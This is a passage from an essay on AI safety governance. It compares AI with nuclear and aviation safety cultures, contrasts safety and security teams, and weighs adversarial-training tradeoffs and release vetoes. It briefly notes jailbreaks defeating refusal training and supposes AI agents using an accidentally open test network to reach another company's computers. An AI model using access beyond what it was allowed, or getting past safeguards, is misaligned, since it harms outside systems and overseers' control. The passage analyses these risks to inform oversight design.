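Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Many concern weapons and treaties. A newer group, which Hatz describes as quite optimistic, concerns safety regulation within countries. In some of these newer works, researchers suggest requiring developers to show that risks are below a set level before they go ahead, as nuclear operators must.

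The review also lists important differences. AI is software, it changes unusually fast, and private companies dominate its development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear technology. Inspectors can't easily verify what a model does or who has a copy. Experts also disagree about how serious the risks are, and no event has united them as the bombing of Hiroshima united experts on nuclear weapons.

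Four differences matter most for safety culture, and they don't weaken every practice equally.

| What AI lacks | What becomes harder to copy | What may still work |
|---|---|---|
| A settled science of how models fail | Calculating accident rates | Deciding who can stop a test |
| Products that stay the same for years | Pooling records from many similar machines | Studying mistakes in how staff run tests |
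| Strong regulators | Compulsory grounding and independent investigation | Confidential reporting to an outside body |
| Decades of investigated accidents | Checklists that past failures have refined | Rehearsing invented incidents |

The first difference limits what a developer can promise. Dobbe notes that the *International AI Safety Report*, which 96 experts wrote in 2025, concluded that the best available methods did not provide quantitative estimates or guarantees like those in other safety-critical fields. A developer that asks for proof of a one-in-a-million risk will therefore get a number that nobody can defend. It can still ask whether the person who receives an overnight alert is allowed to act on it.

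Weak regulation may matter more than the missing science. Airlines and nuclear operators built their safety cultures under agencies that could ground an aircraft or shut down a reactor. AI developers face much less outside pressure to maintain their safety habits. Even strong agencies can lose their independence, though. During the certification of the 737 MAX, FAA managers overruled their own engineers, according to a Congressional investigation that Barkett and colleagues cite.

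The older industries also took a long time to achieve their good safety records. Nuclear plants had supplied electricity for about three decades before Chernobyl led experts to coin the term "safety culture". It may be fairer to compare AI with aviation in the 1920s than with aviation now. Commercial aviation survived its early crashes because each killed a limited number of people and left wreckage that investigators could examine. AI developers can't count on their worst failures being so limited.

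Hatz argues that comparisons can help even when two technologies differ, because they supply useful concepts, show which policies are unlikely to work and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These are good reasons to look for ideas in nuclear power, but somebody still has to test whether a practice works at an AI developer.

### What safety and security staff each overlook

The researchers cited so far in this section mostly treat attackers as a side issue. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that developers and governments should name safety and security as separate aims, because specialists in one can overlook what specialists in the other would notice.

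Safety teams can forget that people will attack their safeguards. Training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests works fairly well with ordinary users, but much less well against people who use jailbreaks. Qi and colleagues searched a technical report on one of Meta's Llama models and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never about the security of AI. This is weak evidence, because a report can describe attacks without using the word "security", but it suggests that safety thinking shaped the document more than security thinking did.

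Security teams make the opposite mistake when they dismiss a safeguard because somebody can get past it. Developers can put a hidden mark in AI-generated text or images that software can recognise later. A skilled attacker can remove the mark, so it fails as a security measure, but it still helps identify AI-generated pictures shared by the much larger number of people who don't try to hide where they came from.

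Medical devices show what can happen when rules don't mention security. American manufacturers already had to manage the risks of their devices, but the Food and Drug Administration still had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and Congress passed a law on it in 2022. Qi and colleagues worry that "AI safety" laws could leave the same gap if researchers assume the term includes attacks and officials assume it doesn't. International talks are harder still, because Chinese and Russian each use one word for both safety and security.

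The two aims can also conflict inside a model. Engineers can train an image classifier on examples that an attacker has altered. This makes it harder to fool but often less accurate on normal images. Suppose a hospital can choose between two models, with these invented figures:

| | Correct on normal images | Correct on altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95% | 5% |
| Training against attacks | 87% | 45% |

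The second model loses 8 percentage points on normal images and gains 40 on altered ones. If *a* is the share of images that attackers have altered, it makes fewer mistakes overall only when:

40*a* > 8(1 − *a*), or *a* > 1/6

A hospital that rarely expects attacks should probably choose the first model and control who can submit images. A safety team would overlook altered images if it considered only average accuracy, while a security team focused only on the worst case might accept more misdiagnoses than necessary.

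### One team or two?

Qi and colleagues want both aims to be explicit, but this leaves open whether a developer should have one team or two, and each arrangement has drawbacks.

| | One merged team | Two separate teams |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Staff know where to go, but the people who protect honest reporters also look for spies | Staff may trust the safety team more, but a warning can reach the wrong team |
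| Testing | Testers can study accidents that help attackers, but the leader's preferred method may crowd out the other | Each team keeps its own methods, but neither may test the gaps between them |
| Release | Leaders get one recommendation and may never hear about disagreements | Leaders see both views and have to choose between them |

Suppose an engineer leaves a test network connected to the internet by mistake, and AI agents use the connection to reach another company's computers. If safety and security are separate teams, she may not know which to tell, because nobody intended harm but the other company's systems are under attack. She may keep quiet if the teams are merged, for fear of an insider investigation. A developer could avoid both problems by having one place to report incidents and separate safety and security investigators. The security team would get the technical facts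 immediately so that it could close the connection and warn the other company. It would learn the engineer's name only if there were signs that she had acted on purpose.

The safety and security teams could test the same scenarios but report their results separately. If a filter blocks 99 per cent of harmful requests from ordinary users but an expert gets past it in an hour, a single average would hide the expert's success. The safety team would have good reason to keep the filter, but the security team would have equally good reason not to rely on it when deciding whether the model is safe to release.

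Release decisions need the most protection from commercial pressure. Barkett and colleagues recommend that safety staff report to managers who aren't responsible for launch dates, and that anyone who overrules an objection should answer it in writing. They also want each stage of a release to require evidence of safety, so that staff don't have to prove danger to stop it. The same rules would suit security staff. Either team could then hold a release, and the other couldn't cancel the hold.

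Two vetoes would slow releases, and cautious staff might use them too often. The vetoes could also delay urgent security fixes, as safety testing can at a refinery. The teams would need to agree in advance which fixes can go ahead immediately, who can approve them at night and how to undo one that causes harm.
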